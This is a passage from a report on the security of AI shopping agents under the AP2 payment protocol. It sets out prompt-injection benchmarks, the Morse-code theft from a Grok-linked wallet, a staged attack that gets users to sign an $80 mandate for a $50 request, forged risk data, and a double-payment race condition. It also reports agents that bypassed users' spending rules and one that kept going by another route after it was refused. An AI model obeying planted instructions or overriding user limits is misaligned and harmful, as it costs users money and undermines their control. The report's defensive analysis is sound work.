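With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT 5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without extra filters, while the others ran through their public services, which may include filters. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust yet on the same benchmark. The July table doesn't cover the models that OpenAI and Google have released since.

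These rates are low, but a popular listing may reach many agents. If a million agents each read one planted instruction and 0.2% obeyed it, about 2,000 would act for the attacker. A real attack could succeed much more or less often than the benchmark average.

Fixed sets of attacks can also overstate the robustness of a model that has become good at resisting familiar ones. Anthropic therefore also ran adaptive tests, in which the attacker refines the text based on how models respond. The next table shows the results with extended reasoning switched on. A scenario counts as breached if at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the other two.

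| Setting | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts, Opus 5 | Scenarios breached, Opus 5 | Scenarios breached, Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 7.1% | 0.5% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Writing code | 7.0% | 0.6% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The browser test is the closest to shopping. Its attack success rate fell by a factor of more than eight between two versions of the same model line, and no attack succeeded with all safeguards on. Zero successes out of 129 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Persistence helped attackers in the coding test, where only 0.6% of attempts succeeded but 200 attempts per scenario were enough to breach almost a third of the scenarios.

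Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That argument is weaker for a dishonest merchant, who can buy access to a public model, test product descriptions on it in private and publish only the one that worked.

Older results roughly show the longer trend. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted an attack success rate of 23.6% over 123 test cases for Claude's browser agent in August 2025, before Anthropic added protections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, a few months later, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 33.6% within ten attempts. These figures come from different tests, so calculating a ratio between them would be misleading. But the direction is clear, and the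 comparisons between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which used the same tests, show large falls in attack success.

A model's rank on one test is also a poor guide to its rank on another. Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but without safeguards it failed in 29.7% of attempts in the browser. Sonnet 5 had the highest failure rate of the four Claude models on the benchmark and the lowest in the browser, at 0.9%. A company choosing a model for a shopping agent would therefore have to test it on shopping tasks.

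These tests also count only harmful and irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, which a well-trained model has some chance of recognising as wrong. They don't measure subtler steering, such as getting an agent to recommend the second-best camera, which looks like ordinary work. The near-zero rates may therefore overstate how well current models would resist the ranking attack from the AP2 study.

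Two other findings from late 2026 are less reassuring. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A message saying that the cardholder has already approved the more expensive camera is one such claim. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported on tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed their users' rules and raised the spending limit if they could read the one-time passwords emailed to the user.

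### Documented losses

There is little good evidence of real shopping agents being tricked into bad purchases. The clearest documented theft using injected instructions was a cryptocurrency transfer that involved neither a shop nor a mandate.

In May 2026, somebody took about 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, also lists the case. The theft depended on a second system, Bankrbot, a trading bot that could move the wallet's funds.

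CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed the attack. A change in the wallet's permissions had expanded its ability to make transfers. The attacker then posted a Morse code message on X. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot carried out the transfer. Nobody stole a private key. CryptoSlate could not examine the attacker's post, which has since been deleted, so its exact wording is unconfirmed.

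The case shows the danger of messages between agents. Grok only translated some text, which is harmless in most settings. The harm came when another agent treated its public reply as a payment order from the wallet's owner. A filter that searched incoming posts for suspicious English could have missed the Morse code. Requiring separate authorisation for every transfer would have worked whatever the encoding.

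The fake shops that CBS News reported are closer to ordinary shopping, but in those cases bots steered human shoppers, and nobody had to inject an instruction. The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. AP2 had no complete public deployment when Aviv and colleagues studied it, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack may also go unnoticed, because if the user receives a mediocre camera and the records are in order, the most likely explanation is that the agent made a poor choice.

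### Training, filters and separation

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads and put filters around the model. Anthropic uses two filters in some of its products. One checks the results of tool calls for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them. The other checks the calls the model makes and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both filters. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a detection product called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", a technique for setting untrusted input apart from the rest of what the model reads.

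Training and filters have the practical advantage of letting the agent keep reading everything. They can also make up for a weak model. In the browser test, the two filters together cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. Results were less consistent in other tests. In the coding test, adding only the incoming filter to Mythos 5 barely changed the share of successful attempts, and the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40.

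Neither defence can guarantee protection, because both depend on recognising hostile text and attackers keep inventing new wording. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Neither defence does much against a false specification either, because it contains no instruction to recognise.

The alternative is to keep untrusted text from influencing important decisions. Microsoft's FIDES does this with information-flow control, which PYMNTS describes as a deterministic way of preventing indirect injection. In such a system, every piece of data has a label recording its source, and anything the agent derives from the data inherits the label. Ordinary code then refuses certain actions if they depend on data with the wrong label. The code doesn't need to judge whether the text is hostile, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker.

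Aviv and colleagues recommend similar measures for AP2. The system records the origin of merchant text and tool results, and the agent treats both as information about the transaction, never as permission. The system also converts each tool's results into typed fields in a format fixed in advance. In the camera purchase, the shop's reply would become a product identifier, a price in cents and a stock count, with no field for an instruction to pay somebody else.

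This protects the format of the data, but a shop can still put a false number in the right field. The larger problem is that shopping requires reading what merchants write. A user who wants a camera that is comfortable for small hands needs an agent that can interpret descriptions and reviews, and no fixed set of fields will cover every request like that. If the label rules stop all merchant text from influencing the choice, the agent can do little more than sort by price.

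How strictly a decision is protected should depend on how much harm it can do. The payee, spending limit, delivery address and choice of payment card should come only from the user or from records the user has approved, and ordinary code should enforce this rule. Louck similarly favours showing the payment destination openly and cleaning up description fields over relying on a model to detect deception. Merchant text can then influence which of the approved cameras the agent picks. Training and filters are a reasonable defence there, because a failure usually means a disappointing camera, which the user may be able to return.

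## Getting the user to sign too broad a mandate

In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that sets its own permissions, and the user then approves it. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. An attacker who manipulates the agent at this stage may get the user to sign limits loose enough that the attacker doesn't need to bypass them.

Before an agent buys something in the user's absence, AP2's documentation requires it to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. This should catch honest misunderstandings, such as an agent mistakenly thinking the user wants two cameras. It is less useful against manipulation, because the same agent writes both the summary and the mandate.

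### A $50 request and an $80 mandate

Aviv and colleagues built a demonstration around a user who wants one camera for no more than $50 and won't be present for the purchase. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents. One of them, the consent sub-agent, compares each draft mandate with the user's request. Its original instructions tell it to raise a warning if the draft exceeds the user's limit or omits a restriction the user asked for. The attack then has three steps:

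1. A software update changes the consent sub-agent's instructions, so that it accepts departures from the request if the circumstances seem to justify them (T-23 in the list by Aviv and colleagues).
2. A malicious merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and that checkout will settle who receives the payment (T-1).
3. The merchant's price-quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the draft and, having no payee to copy, leaves out the list of allowed payees (T-4).

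The consent sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning. The trusted surface then shows the user the real terms: a single camera with an expected price of $50, a maximum of $80, and no fixed payee. It describes the last two as leeway for the checkout. The user sees a plausible reason and no warning, and signs.

| Term | Mandate that fits the request | Mandate the user signed | Effect on a payment |
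|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5000 (cents) | 8000 | $80 passes |
| Minimum | None | 5000 | $45 fails |
| Allowed payees | A list of approved shops | No list | Any payee passes |

The merchant later signs a checkout for the same camera at $80. The agent closes both mandates with its own key, and the credential provider finds that $80 is within the range. The user pays $30 more than the limit they gave, even though every signature is valid.

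AP2 requires the amount to fall between the minimum and the maximum, so a credential provider would have to refuse payment if the camera's price dropped to $45. The minimum therefore rules out every price the user was willing to pay except $50, a perverse effect that Aviv and colleagues don't discuss.

The missing payee list could cost more than the extra $30 if someone else also gained control of the agent, because the credential provider would no longer refuse an unfamiliar merchant. The open Checkout Mandate can contain its own list of merchants, but the merchant checks that list, and a dishonest one has no reason to reject its own sale.

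This attack requires a lot of the merchant, which must control both a catalogue entry and a quoting tool, and must also find a weakened consent sub-agent or create one by influencing the software's release. However, many shopping agents may have no consent sub-agent. These agents would also raise no warning, so the merchant could attack them without having to find or create a weakened sub-agent.

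### Which fix breaks which link

Aviv and colleagues propose a fix for each step. For the weakened sub-agent, the developer treats its instructions as part of the software release, with a version number and a record of every change. The shopping agent rejects instructions that don't belong to an approved release. Ordinary code outside the model also enforces the rule about warnings, so the $80 draft would trigger one however persuasive the merchant's text was.

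The rule that merchant text counts as information and never as permission addresses the problem with the catalogue text. The merchant could still quote a price or a fee, but its statements about headroom could no longer loosen the terms of the draft mandate.

Code converts the quoting tool's results into typed fields and checks each one. If the format requires a payee, a result without one fails. But 8000 is a valid amount, so this check wouldn't lower the ceiling.

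Aviv and colleagues therefore add a final check at the trusted surface. The surface displays the exact maximum, with a notice if there is no payee restriction, and signs only the data it displayed. It does not sign a mandate whose maximum exceeds the user's limit, or one with no payee restriction unless the user explicitly authorised that.

This last check is probably the most valuable because it comes after every step the merchant can influence and only compares two numbers. It works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit directly from the user, for example through a form field. If the agent supplies the limit instead, a manipulated agent can enter $80.

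### Other gaps between consent and signature

In the camera demonstration, the user saw the terms and signed them. Four related failures can also make a mandate differ from what the user agreed to, and they need different remedies.

| Failure | What the user sees | What the approval produces |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in missing limits (T-6) | The real terms, broader than the request | A valid mandate with those terms |
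| The summary differs from the signed fields (T-7, T-8) | "$50" on the genuine screen | A valid mandate for $80 |
| An attacker hijacks the approval screen (T-45) | A decoy | A valid mandate that the user never saw |
| A look-alike prompt imitates the approval screen (T-47) | A convincing imitation | No mandate, only a "yes" |

The first failure can happen without an attacker. Suppose a user asks for "a decent camera for my trip" and mentions no price. To complete the task, the agent may choose a $300 limit and allow any shop, when it should have asked the user. Since constraints are optional, verifiers check only the ones that are present. A trusted surface could prevent the worst cases by refusing any open Payment Mandate that has no maximum or no payee list.

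A mismatch between the summary and the signed fields is a fault in the display. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the user the content of the mandate, but its sample request to a user's wallet shows how a mismatch could arise. The agent supplies two separate objects in the request. One has the text for the confirmation screen, including a merchant name and "USD 150.00". The other has the mandates to be signed, with the amount written as 15000. A compromised agent could put $50 in the first object and $80 in the second, and the sample has no step to compare them. The safest design ignores the agent's display text and builds the screen from the fields that the user's key will sign.

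Selective disclosure allows a subtler version (T-8), in which the trusted surface receives one value for a hidden field and the verifier later uses a different signed value. The trusted surface can guard against this by resolving every hidden field itself before displaying the mandate.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the commerce protocol's guide to using AP2, requires the shopping platform to verify the merchant's signature before showing the user a checkout. This stops the agent from displaying an offer the merchant never made, but it doesn't help with an open mandate, which the user signs before any checkout exists.

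An accurate display doesn't protect the user if an attacker hijacks the approval screen. Malicious software might cover the screen with a harmless request, such as permission to send notifications, and use the user's tap to approve the mandate underneath. Aviv and colleagues class this as authority spoofing, because the signature is attributed to a user who thought they were approving something else. The device must stop other software from covering the approval screen or capturing the user's response. AP2 recommends using the Digital Credentials API to request approval where possible. This interface passes the request to the user's wallet through the browser or operating system.

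A malicious tool server can bypass the trusted surface by showing the user a prompt that looks like an AP2 approval. It can do this through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets tool servers ask the user questions through the agent's own app. The user's "yes" creates no signed mandate, so a verifier that follows AP2 would refuse to act on it. The answer could still do harm if the agent treats it as permission to draft a broader mandate, or if a company later presents it as consent. An app can reduce the risk by giving the trusted surface an appearance that tool servers can't reproduce and by never accepting spending approval anywhere else.

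### How well people read approval screens

The camera demonstration assumes the user's approval. Nobody appears to have tested AP2 mandates on the public, but cryptocurrency wallet users face a similar task when they approve signing requests.

In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. About 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but they rarely looked at the expiry time. If shoppers behave similarly, most would look at an $80 maximum but would be less likely to notice that a mandate lasts a month when it should last an hour. A missing payee list may be even harder to spot because nothing appears on the screen.

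Qin and Duan then compared a copy of MetaMask's standard signing screen with one that added a plain-language explanation and a colour-coded risk label. On the standard screen, 36.5% of participants signed a request that would have given somebody unlimited access to their tokens, compared with 9.8% on the new screen. Approval of a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. Participants were also more willing to sign harmless requests on the new screen, so it didn't just make them refuse everything.

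These figures warrant caution for two reasons. Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but the percentages and statistical tests fit groups of 52 and 51, and they don't explain the difference. The new screen also labelled dangerous requests as high risk, so the study can't separate the effect of understanding a request from that of obeying a warning. Software can recognise unlimited access as dangerous from the request alone, but a wallet would have no reason to flag an $80 limit unless it knew the user had asked for $50.

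*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people the original request helps. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions about actions an AI agent proposed in email, document and procurement tasks. Half of the actions broke one of the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
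|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. The results suggest that the camera buyer would have been more likely to notice the $80 ceiling was too high if the screen had shown their own words, "no more than $50", beside it. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions.

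The volunteers also knew that their job was to review an agent's actions. People busy with something else do much worse. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with an AI agent on everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, while an attack turned the agent against them. Only 8.6% noticed. These participants weren't confirming payments, so the figure doesn't predict how many shoppers would miss an inflated limit. But the state of mind of a shopper who has delegated a purchase is probably closer to that of these participants than to that of a volunteer reviewer.

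Li, Dai and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and when people could easily check the problem. A notice reading "this limit is $30 above the one you set" that requires a separate response would meet both conditions, whereas a general reminder to review the terms would meet neither.

### What repeated requests do to attention

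People in these experiments made at most a dozen or so decisions. Regular users of agents may face many more. The best evidence of what happens then comes from software development, where agents often ask permission to run commands or change files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that participants became less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when rushed. This makes a long record of approvals poor evidence of what a user wants. A shopping agent that infers its user's usual limits from past approvals might be relying on ones the user gave without paying attention.

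Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Since the sample contains only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

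An attacker can deliberately create approval fatigue, even though shopping should produce fewer prompts than programming and people may take more care when money is involved. AP2 doesn't restrict how often an agent may send drafts to the trusted surface, so a compromised agent could send a series of almost identical requests until the user stopped reading, then raise the spending limit in the next one. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. A trusted surface could counter repeated requests by highlighting what has changed since the last draft or blocking new drafts for a while after a refusal.

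Open mandates reduce the number of prompts because one approval can cover a purchase that the agent makes later, or a series of purchases if the user allows it. However, the user has more to lose from each mistake when mandates are broad. Narrow mandates limit that loss but require more prompts, which the user may read less carefully.

### A safeguard or a way to shift blame

AP2's design rests on the user's approval. Its documentation calls the user "the ultimate authority", and the protocol aims to tie payments to proof of what the user intended. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which now hosts AP2, lists verifiable evidence of user intent among the things that today's payment systems barely support.

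One good reason to keep a person involved is that only the user knows what they wanted. Another is that no language model runs the trusted surface, so text that takes over the agent can't trigger approval. Approval also comes before any money moves, so a mistake can be corrected without losing money. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people stopped 45% of the harmful actions even with the least informative screen.

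The opposing view is that approval mostly creates a record that companies can use against the user. A signature looks the same whether or not the user read the terms. Once a set of mandates and receipts passes its checks, AP2 treats them as evidence of what the user and each company "saw". If the summary shown to the user differed from the signed fields, that evidence is false. In the camera case, the evidence would be accurate but misleading, because the user did see $80, next to the merchant's excuse for it. The company that runs the trusted surface also decides how clearly to display the terms, but the signature records only that the user accepted them. Whether the user then bears the loss depends on the rules for disputes.

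The evidence supports keeping the approval step but not relying on it as the main safeguard against a manipulated draft. The blame argument is most convincing when software could have caught the problem. In the camera demonstration, a few lines of code could have detected that $80 is more than $50, without the risk of fatigue that comes with human review.

Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor without human reviewers, letting it block actions by itself. The monitor tracks what the agent has done and compares each proposed action with the user's instructions. With it, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The tests used small open models and scripted attacks, and an attack strategy designed to evade the monitor doubled the first agent's count to 12.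 The results aren't directly comparable with those from human reviewers, because the tests were different, but they show that a large share of the work doesn't need a person's attention.

Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear violations to the automatic check and asking the user about uncertain cases. For the camera, code would reject the $80 ceiling, and the user would decide whether this was the right model. This works only if the user has stated a limit. If the user asks only for "a decent camera", the code has nothing to compare with the draft, so the trusted surface would have to ask for a maximum before letting the agent propose one.

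## Spending limits and risk checks outside the agent

A maximum amount signed by the user is supposed to hold even if an attacker takes over the agent. AP2 is designed on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, so it relies on verifiers running ordinary code to refuse any payment outside the signed constraints. This works only if the mandate contains the right constraints and the verifiers enforce them.

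### How a verifier checks the limits

In the overnight camera purchase, the verification rules in AP2 require three steps from the credential provider:

1. The provider verifies the signatures on the open and closed Payment Mandates and the links between them.
2. If the user fixed a value in the open mandate, such as a particular card, the provider confirms that the closed mandate contains the same value.
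3. The provider tests the closed mandate against each constraint and refuses the payment if any constraint fails.

Step 3 checks the $50 limit by comparing the payment's currency and amount with those in the limit. It checks a payee list by confirming that the shop is on it. Other constraints can restrict the card, the payment date and the firm that starts a bank transfer.

The payee test depends on how the code identifies a shop. AP2 requires every merchant record to have an identifier and a name, but its example of a payee list leaves out the identifiers. A verifier that compared only names would accept a fake shop using an approved shop's name.

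The merchant follows the same steps for the Checkout Mandates. The cart has to contain every item the user asked for and nothing else. If an agent added a $5 memory card to a $45 camera, the merchant would have to refuse the order even though the total is within the limit.

### The worst case for a $50 mandate

Suppose an attacker controls the agent and can make it sign anything. The open Payment Mandate allows up to $50 per payment, so the largest possible loss is:

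`worst loss = number of accepted payments × $50`

If the mandate also has a cumulative budget, the loss can't exceed that budget.

AP2 doesn't require credential providers to reject overlapping mandates, so the table shows the worst case for a provider that accepts them but enforces every constraint. The table assumes that the agent makes one payment a minute and that the bank doesn't intervene.

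| Limits besides the $50 maximum | Payments of $50 | Worst loss | Who can receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour expiry | 60 | $3,000 | Any merchant |
| One-hour expiry, approved shops only | 60 | $3,000 | Approved shops |
| Ten-minute expiry, approved shops only | 10 | $500 | Approved shops |
| One-hour expiry, $50 budget | 1 | $50 | Any merchant |
| One-hour expiry, approved shops only, $50 budget | 1 | $50 | Approved shops |

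The payee list doesn't change the total, but it stops an attacker from opening a shop, taking the money and sending nothing. The money goes to shops the user chose, so a user who receives 60 unwanted cameras can at least try to return them.

A short expiry protects less than the table suggests, because the agent can make payments less than a minute apart. At one payment a second, a ten-minute mandate would allow 600 payments, or $30,000. The card's credit limit or the bank's fraud checks would probably stop the payments long before that. A short expiry is more useful against a thief who finds the mandate later.

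Only the budget directly limits total spending. Dakota, a payments company that also uses mandates for agents, requires an overall ceiling when a customer adds a payee to a mandate. Otherwise each payee would have a separate budget, and adding payees would raise the total without changing the approved amounts.

In AP2, a budget works only together with the constraint for repeat purchases, and the definition of that constraint is ambiguous. AP2 allows a payment if the "current occurrences" do not exceed the permitted maximum, so a programmer who counted only earlier payments would allow two purchases under a maximum of one. A $50 budget would still cap the total at any one credential provider, but the budget field doesn't specify its unit, so a verifier could read 5000 as $5,000 instead of $50.

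### Harm inside the limit

These checks can't determine whether a permitted purchase is a good one, so the poor $49 camera still passes. An agent can also pay $50 for an approved camera that another approved shop sells for $30, because the constraints cap the price but don't require the best offer.

The delivery address is a more serious gap. AP2 defines two constraints for the open Checkout Mandate, one for merchants and one for items, and neither covers the address. A hijacked agent could order the right camera from an honest shop at a fair price and have it sent to the attacker. Implementers may define an address constraint, but merchants that don't recognise it would have to refuse the order.

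A cap on each user's loss doesn't cap the attacker's total income. A merchant that got 100,000 agents to overpay by $5 each would collect an extra $500,000, and many of the users might never notice.

### Faults in AP2's sample code

These worst cases assume that verifiers follow the rules. Louck examined a June 2026 copy of Google's sample code for AP2 0.2.0 and reported 14 faults, some of which would remove the limits altogether.

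| Where Louck places the fault | Number | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Python sample only | 3 | Merchant server doesn't identify callers; credential provider doesn't identify callers; a missing file turns off the certificate check |
| Both the Python and Go samples | 8 | One payment token can pay twice; two other timing faults in handling tokens; a timing fault in counting repeat purchases; an arithmetic fault in the budget; clashing file names for mandates; mandates in debug logs; revoked tokens accepted |
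| The specification | 3 | Payee limits not enforced; no check that a nonce is new; a user's email address accepted without proof |

If the code doesn't enforce the payee list, an attacker's shop can take the money despite the user's restrictions. The timing fault in counting repeat purchases could let two simultaneous payments each be counted as the first.

The evidence for thirteen of the faults comes only from code analysis. Louck's live test of the merchant server shows that anyone who can reach the server can call its functions, but not that a stranger could complete a purchase, because a call to the checkout function must also include a payment token and the identifier of a Checkout Mandate.

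### Coding errors and gaps in the specification

A company that writes its own verifier can avoid the samples' coding errors, but it may reproduce a gap in the specification without noticing. Louck argues that 11 of the 14 faults persist regardless of implementation, because they are in the specification or in both samples. That claim is too strong for the eight coding errors. For example, a new verifier that locked its token store properly wouldn't have the timing faults, even if both samples do.

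The missing payee check also looks more like a coding error than a gap in the specification. Under AP2, if a mandate has a list of payees, the payee must be on it, and the credential provider must check every constraint. Louck elsewhere traces the fault to how AP2's code validates its inputs, which supports this reading. The gap in the specification is that AP2 doesn't require a mandate to have a payee list.

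The other two labels have better support. AP2's verification rules leave the nonce check to a separate draft, which makes it a matter of policy. AP2 also doesn't specify how to prove that an email address belongs to the agent's user.

Louck reported the faults to Google on 6 July 2026 and planned to release the exploit code on 4 October. Google refused the reports because of the tier they fell into, so the refusal doesn't show that it thought the faults weren't real. In the paper, dated 27 July, Louck records only one repair among 33 findings across three platforms, a lock that the agent marketplace CoralOS had put around a budget check in version 1.4.0. Louck lists no repair for AP2. AP2's documentation kept its rule on double spending after the disclosure, so verifiers may still accept overlapping mandates.

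Companies that copied Google's samples won't automatically receive any corrections Google has since made. According to the AP2 FAQ, developers can use the samples as templates, although the samples only imitate payment firms. A company that started from the June code should test its copy for all 14 faults.

### One token, two payments

The clearest measurement concerns a payment token that should work only once. In AP2's sample code, the checkout function looks up the token in a file, confirms that nobody has used it, makes the payment and then marks the token as used. About 70 lines of code separate the check from the mark, and nothing locks the file in between. Suppose two copies of a request arrive together at a server with two workers, which are separate running copies of the same program:

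1. Worker A finds the token unused.
2. Worker B finds the token unused.
3. Worker A makes the payment and marks the token as used.
4. Worker B makes the payment again.

This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order of nearly simultaneous events. Louck reproduced the token store and ran 200 trials of each set-up.

| Set-up | Trials with a double payment |
|---|---|
| One worker | 0% |
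| Two workers, 0.1 milliseconds between check and mark | 30% |
| Two workers, 2 milliseconds between check and mark | 57% |
| Two workers, with synchronised requests | 100% |

One worker is safe because the sample never pauses between the check and the mark, so it finishes one request before it starts the next. In a real shop, requests may overlap, because a call to a payment firm usually takes much longer than 2 milliseconds and many servers handle other requests while they wait. Adding such a wait to the sample could make even a single worker vulnerable, though Louck didn't test this.

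A budget might not prevent the second payment. The credential provider adds $50 to its running total when it approves the Payment Mandate and releases the token. If the merchant's side uses the token twice, the user could pay $100 while the provider's total stays at $50. A real payment processor or card network might refuse the second charge.

To fix the fault, the server must check the token and mark it as used in one indivisible operation, as the one-use register does for mandates. *A Server-Side Model for Gating Agent-Initiated Human-Sourced Asynchronous HTTP Tasks* (Choo, 2026) applies this principle to agents that pay for work done by people. In its model, the server uses up a one-time value in the same operation that accepts the payment, and no work starts before then.

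In Choo's proposal, the agent also attaches a key to each request and reuses it if it repeats that request. The server can then recognise a genuine retry and return to the original task without charging again. The proposal is an individual draft that describes a model, not an adopted standard.

### Structural and semantic attacks

Louck classifies the double payment as a structural attack, meaning an attacker can carry it out in a way that always succeeds, whichever language model the agent uses. An attack is semantic if its success depends on the model, as with the planted payment addresses that fooled some models and not others. Better training can help a model resist a planted address, but it can't prevent the double payment, which is possible because the token store lacks a lock.

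The race counts as a structural attack because it always succeeds when the attacker synchronises the requests, although it succeeds less often with random timing. The definition assumes each platform's default settings, so a company can block some structural attacks by changing those settings or adding a check, such as a list of permitted payment destinations.

An attacker may need both kinds of weakness to steal from the camera buyer. Even if the credential provider ignores the payee list, an honest agent wouldn't send $50 to an unknown shop, so the attacker also has to mislead the agent or steal its key. A model that better resists manipulation is less likely to be misled, and an enforced payee list stops the payment even if the agent is misled.

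Louck concludes that no protocol patch prevents a semantic attack. A patch can't stop the agent from being manipulated, but AP2's constraints can still prevent or reduce the resulting loss. Louck's other conclusion, that developers can't secure agent payments just by improving the models, is stronger.

### A gateway in front of the payment services

PCAT, the filter that Louck built to identify callers, also checks the budget and deducts each payment in one locked operation to keep simultaneous payments within budget. In one test with a budget of 100 units, three requests for 60 units each arrived at the same time. PCAT accepted one and rejected the other two.

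Louck then put PCAT in front of the two workers that had paid twice, and it allowed no double payments in 200 trials. Four copies of PCAT sharing one database also allowed none in 200 trials. The shared database matters because a lock inside one copy can't stop another copy from accepting the same token. PCAT added about 0.015 milliseconds to an ordinary request and about 0.2 milliseconds for verifying a signed reply, excluding network time.

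PCAT can act only on web traffic that passes through it. By Louck's account, six of the 14 AP2 faults are in code behind the gateway:

- unenforced payee limits
- missing nonce checks
- acceptance of revoked tokens
- the certificate check that a missing file turns off
- clashing file names
- mandates in debug logs

A company that installed PCAT could therefore still pay a shop that the user hadn't approved. To prevent this, it would have to correct the credential provider's code so that it checks the payee against the list of approved shops, which should take only a few lines.

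The published tests cover four of the other eight faults, namely the double payment, the two failures to identify callers and the unproven user identity. PCAT also can't protect a service that an attacker can reach by another route, or a tool server that runs on the agent's own machine and doesn't use web requests.

The gateway adds new code to the path of every payment. Louck reports fixing four vulnerabilities in PCAT before its release and recommends an independent review before anyone deploys it.

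### Risk data written by a fraudster

Spending limits protect users from their own agents, but they don't protect a cardholder from a stranger with a stolen card, because the stranger can set the limits. Payment firms therefore also estimate the risk of fraud and may ask for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time password or a check by the cardholder's bank.

Aviv and colleagues showed on their test system how a fraudster could get around this extra check (threat T-34). A fraudster with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent, which sends a Payment Mandate together with `risk_data`, a set of signals that payment firms use to judge the risk of fraud. The fraudster has the agent put two false entries in `risk_data`, a low risk score and a claim that the buyer has already passed the extra identity check.

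The credential provider sees the low score and releases the payment credential, and the payment processor accepts the claim and skips the identity check. Both firms trust data from the buyer's software, so the fraudster doesn't need to trick a language model or forge a signature.

The AP2 specification describes `risk_data` as an optional field in the Payment Mandate, containing signals that the trusted surface collects. But Aviv and colleagues report that in the sample code, the shopping agent fills in this data and can change it, and no verifier checks its source. AP2's verification rules don't include a source check either.

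Aviv and colleagues propose that verifiers accept risk data only inside the signed Payment Mandate or in a separate signed statement that the mandate refers to. The data must follow a registered format and come from an authorised source, such as the trusted surface. The verifier also has to decide which trusted surfaces to rely on, since a fraudster capable of writing a shopping agent could also write a fake approval screen.

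When the user is absent, the agent signs the closed Payment Mandate. If the risk data appears only there, the signature proves only that the agent supplied it. The trusted surface could instead put the data in the open mandate while the user is present. AP2 requires the closed mandate to repeat any value fixed in the open one, so the agent couldn't change the data later. However, the data might be hours old by the time of the purchase and couldn't reflect anything suspicious that happened in between.

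The demonstration doesn't show how often such a fraud would succeed with a real card. Aviv and colleagues didn't test the systems of card networks or card-issuing banks, and AP2 lets the issuing bank demand its own identity check. A bank that relies on its own records could still stop the payment. But if the platform forwards the false data to a card network's fraud system, that data could weaken the network's check too.

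If verifiers reject false data, a fraudster can still omit the field. They therefore have to treat missing risk data as an unknown risk, and ask for the extra identity check when their own information isn't enough to judge that risk.

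## The threat models of the Cloud Security Alliance, AP2's authors and the FIDO Alliance

A fraudster can write false risk data without stealing a key or manipulating a language model, so a designer who guarded only against those two attacks would miss this one. Security teams try to avoid such omissions by drawing up a threat model, a structured statement of who might attack a system, where, with what access and for what purpose. Analysts have applied two general threat-modelling frameworks, STRIDE and MAESTRO, to AP2.

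### STRIDE and its six classes

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is named after the initials of six classes of threat. An analyst lists a system's components and the connections between them, then considers whether each class could arise in each of them.

| Class | Meaning | In the camera purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A thief uses the user's stolen key to sign a new mandate with a $5,000 limit |
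| Tampering | Changing data without permission | The shopping agent lowers the fraud score in the risk data |
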